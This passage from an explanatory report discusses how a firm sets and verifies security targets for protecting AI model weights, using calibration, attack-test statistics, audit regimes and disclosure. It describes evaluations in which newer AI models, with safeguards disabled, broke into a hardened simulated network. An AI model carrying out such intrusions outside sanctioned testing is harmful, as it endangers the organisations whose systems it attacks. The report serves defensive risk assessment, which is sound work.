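For the invented firm, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters most. The same network, with the same defences, stopped every attempt by one model but none by a newer one. A firm that had tested only with the older model would have recorded a susceptibility near zero, which would have been accurate at the time.

The test doesn't show that the newer models could steal the firm's weights. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reservations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results didn't prove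 that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### What a firm can test sooner

The firm can't wait 17 years for thefts, but several of the inputs to its estimate concern events that happen every month.

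The estimate assumes that criminals obtain a working staff password ten times a year. If that is the true average and the cases are independent, the yearly count will fall between 4 and 17 about 97 percent of the time. A count of 25 would show within a year that the assumed average was too low. The firm can test the assumed 30 yearly contacts through other routes in the same way, if it decides beforehand what counts as a contact. These counts don't test the $20 million figure or the chance that an attempt succeeds.

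The firm can also test the people who supply the numbers. Suppose an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities that the firm will know within three months, such as the number of blocked logins or the days needed to install an urgent patch. If the expert is well calibrated, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. Such an expert would miss five or more only about 4 percent of the time, so if this happens the firm should widen all of the expert's ranges, including those for rare events.

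For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a firm has ten passwords stolen a year, at least one will be stolen in 57 percent of months. An analyst who forecasts 57 percent every month will average about 0.25, while one who always forecasts 90 percent will average about 0.36. The firm would need around three years of monthly forecasts to be fairly sure that the gap wasn't luck, so it should score many different questions at once.

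An expert who is well calibrated on frequent events may still judge rare ones badly. Someone who knows the firm's login statistics well, for example, may misjudge what a determined gang can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that even the specialists at AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. One failed forecast proves little about a forecaster, especially without a stated probability. But AISI had also overestimated the doubling time, and a forecaster who errs several times in the same direction should suspect a bias.

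Simulated attacks test susceptibility directly. The 3 ÷ n bound also applies to them, with n as the number of attempts instead of years. If none of 50 independent and realistic attempts succeeds, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 6 percent. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 2 percent, it needs 150 such attempts with no successes, and for 0.6 percent it needs about 500.

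A firm can buy more attempts, though not more years, and AI has made attempts cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so 150 runs at that price would cost about $25,000. Those runs would show less than their number suggests, because a single model may miss the same weakness every time. The firm would do better to divide its budget between several models and human testers, and to report how many attempts each of them made.

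### When to estimate again

Many firms review their risks once a year. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold between reviews. With AISI's earlier figure of eight months, it grows almost threefold. Task length doesn't translate directly into thefts, but a firm's estimate will certainly be wrong if it assumes no change at all.

Suppose the firm requires MFA, which stops 90 percent of credential thefts, and so expects to lose $0.9 million a year to criminals. AI tools then triple the number of attempts through other routes and also triple their chance of success:

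- Stolen credentials: 0.015 thefts a year, as before
- Other routes: 4.5 attempts × 0.06 = 0.27 thefts a year
- Expected annual loss: 0.285 × $20 million = $5.7 million

The firm is now over its $5 million cap although nothing about its own systems has changed.

After the December result, Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. Some of those analyses were less than a year old. A fixed date is useful as a backstop, but the firm should also name events that require a new estimate straight away:

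- **Attackers:** a public test in which an AI model defeats controls like the firm's own.
- **Forecasts:** a count outside the predicted range, such as an 18th stolen password within 12 months.
- **Defences:** a successful attack test, or the failure of a control on which the estimate depends.
- **Value:** the release of a new model by the firm or by a close competitor.
- **Time:** six months since the last estimate.

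The six-month figure is a judgement. The firm should write the list into the target, because managers who have just passed a check have little incentive to look for reasons to repeat it.

A public test of a leading model gives some warning before every criminal can get a similar tool. Haigh put the lag between the best models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, at four to six months, down from the six to 10 months AISI found in internal tests in 2025. Since RAND's SL3 standard takes six to 12 months to introduce, a firm that starts on it only after a warning like the December result will probably finish too late.

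### How targets weaken

Exceptions can also gradually reduce a target's value while the firm keeps meeting it. Suppose a firm grants two exceptions to its MFA rule each month. If each stays open for nine months, the firm will end up with about 18 open at any time. If each expires after two weeks, it will have about one. Someone who tracks only new exceptions would see no difference between the two cases.

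People also learn to meet the measure without improving security. A manager whose bonus depends on passing the yearly attack test has good reason to hire lenient testers, exclude the oldest systems or warn the staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of US security rules in industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and health care, describes several real cases. Companies that handle card payments have to pass automated network scans, but independent evaluators found that some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses. Cloud providers need an authorisation to serve federal agencies, but when the process became slow, some agencies used unauthorised services.

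Rules can become outdated even when no one is trying to evade them. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the US Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The legal authority behind those rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

The most direct way to keep meeting a threshold is to loosen it. Anthropic removed sophisticated and state-backed insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard.

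There is a reasonable case for such an exclusion. An employee recruited by a foreign government can draw on that government's resources, so protection against such a person arguably belongs to a higher security level. A developer that claims to stop attackers it can't stop also misleads everyone who relies on the claim. But the exclusion extended to every employee with standing access to systems that process the weights, which is harder to justify. These employees are best placed to copy the weights, and some might do so for money or out of anger, with no government involved.

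When a developer narrows a standard in the same month it first applies that standard, outsiders can't tell whether its view of the risk has changed or its systems weren't ready, because it would announce a pass in either case. The developer could remove most of the doubt by publishing its results under both the old and the new wording.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers report a wider pattern of some commitments becoming weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. They also note that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards while each company still matches the others.

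The invented firm can adopt a rule that a new threshold applies only from the next assessment, and that the firm reports its result under both the old and new thresholds for a year. Managers can then correct a bad threshold at any time, but they can't use the change to turn a failing result into a pass.

### What outsiders can verify

Mitch and colleagues found that self-assessment alone wasn't enough to ensure that organisations followed security rules. The Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own compliance, but auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found contractors without MFA and with poor management of software flaws. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Health care regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years. When they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found widespread failures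 to protect electronic records.

These failures could have happened without anyone lying. A contractor might sincerely believe that every account required MFA because the policy required it. This is a strong reason to keep the daily outside comparison in the invented firm's MFA requirement.

Audits can also be understaffed or too narrow. US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and was at one point only 60. A government inspector also concluded that the audits were too narrow to properly assess how well organisations protected their electronic records. A certificate is evidence only about what the audit covered, so readers need to know which systems the auditor examined.

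For AI, Mitch and colleagues compare four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main checks | Security they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Third-party audits, network scans and incident reports | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Third-party audits, network scans and incident reports | Medium to low |
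| Self-regulation with government help | No compliance checks | Low |

A firm's own government may have people with skills similar to those of a hostile intelligence service, so government penetration tests might be the only realistic ones for SL4 and above. Mitch and colleagues also suggest offering developers more access to such tests under self-regulation, so a government could begin offering them without new legislation.

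Their ratings are judgements, and they admit that the public data were too limited to show which existing regimes produce the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. There is good evidence that independent checks uncover missing controls, but much weaker evidence that a particular regime prevents thefts.

The laws that refer to developers' frameworks let outsiders check less than an audit would. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including when they use models internally. SaferAI's researchers explain that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anyone can read a published framework, compare it with the previous version and complain about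 a missing threshold, but they can't use it to check the developer's actual security settings, such as those for logins.

A law of this kind can also discourage developers from making precise promises. A promise of "appropriate" security is much harder to break than a promise to meet all 262 controls of RAND's SL3 standard by 31 December. SaferAI's researchers found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the existing frameworks. If developers can be fined for broken promises but the law doesn't require their frameworks to have any minimum content, their lawyers have a reason to add more such phrases.

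Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must submit their frameworks to the EU AI Office, and the frameworks must meet specified criteria for risk management. The Office can therefore object to a vague framework with legal effect, while a member of the public who reads a Californian framework can't. But approving a framework only involves reviewing a document, so it doesn't replace inspecting a data centre.

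Checks inside the company could make up for some of this, but seven of the twelve developers in SaferAI's study scored zero for involving internal auditors, who examine a company's systems on behalf of its board. Some of the seven may have auditors their frameworks don't mention, but outsiders reading those frameworks have no reason to assume that anyone independent has checked.

### What to publish

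Customers, investors and the public have to see some of the results to rely on a firm's targets, but attackers will read the published results too.

The danger of disclosing results depends on how detailed they are. A criminal could use a report that four named administrator accounts lack MFA to choose whom to phish, but would learn almost nothing useful from a report that the firm failed its MFA requirement in March and fixed the problem in April. Most of what outsiders need is this less sensitive kind of information: the threshold, the version of the standard, the systems covered, the assessor, the date, the verdict, and how many attack tests were run and how many succeeded.

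Publishing even a bare verdict can do some harm. If news of a failure led criminals to try a quarter more often, the firm's expected loss after MFA would rise from $0.9 million to about $1.1 million a year until it fixed the problem. This is a reason to delay publication for a few weeks, or a few months if the repair is difficult, but not to withhold the verdict permanently, because determined attackers can probe the firm's systems themselves and customers can't.

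Some regulators already publish failures. According to Mitch and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its enforcement actions online, and the health department lists every breach of health records that affects more than 500 people. They see publication as pressure that works best where an organisation depends on public trust. An AI developer that wants hospitals and banks as customers is in a similar position.

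Publication can also make the checks worse, because a firm that has to publish every failed test has a reason to order easy tests, or fewer of them. The firm could avoid this by letting an independent assessor choose the tests and by publishing the number of attempts along with the number of successful break-ins. A firm with two successful break-ins in 200 attempts would then not look worse than one with none in five, a result that, by the bound above, is compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent.

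The firm can give the full results, including unfixed weaknesses, to an auditor or regulator who has to keep them confidential. The firm then has to protect that report almost as well as the weights, because a thief could use it to plan an attack.
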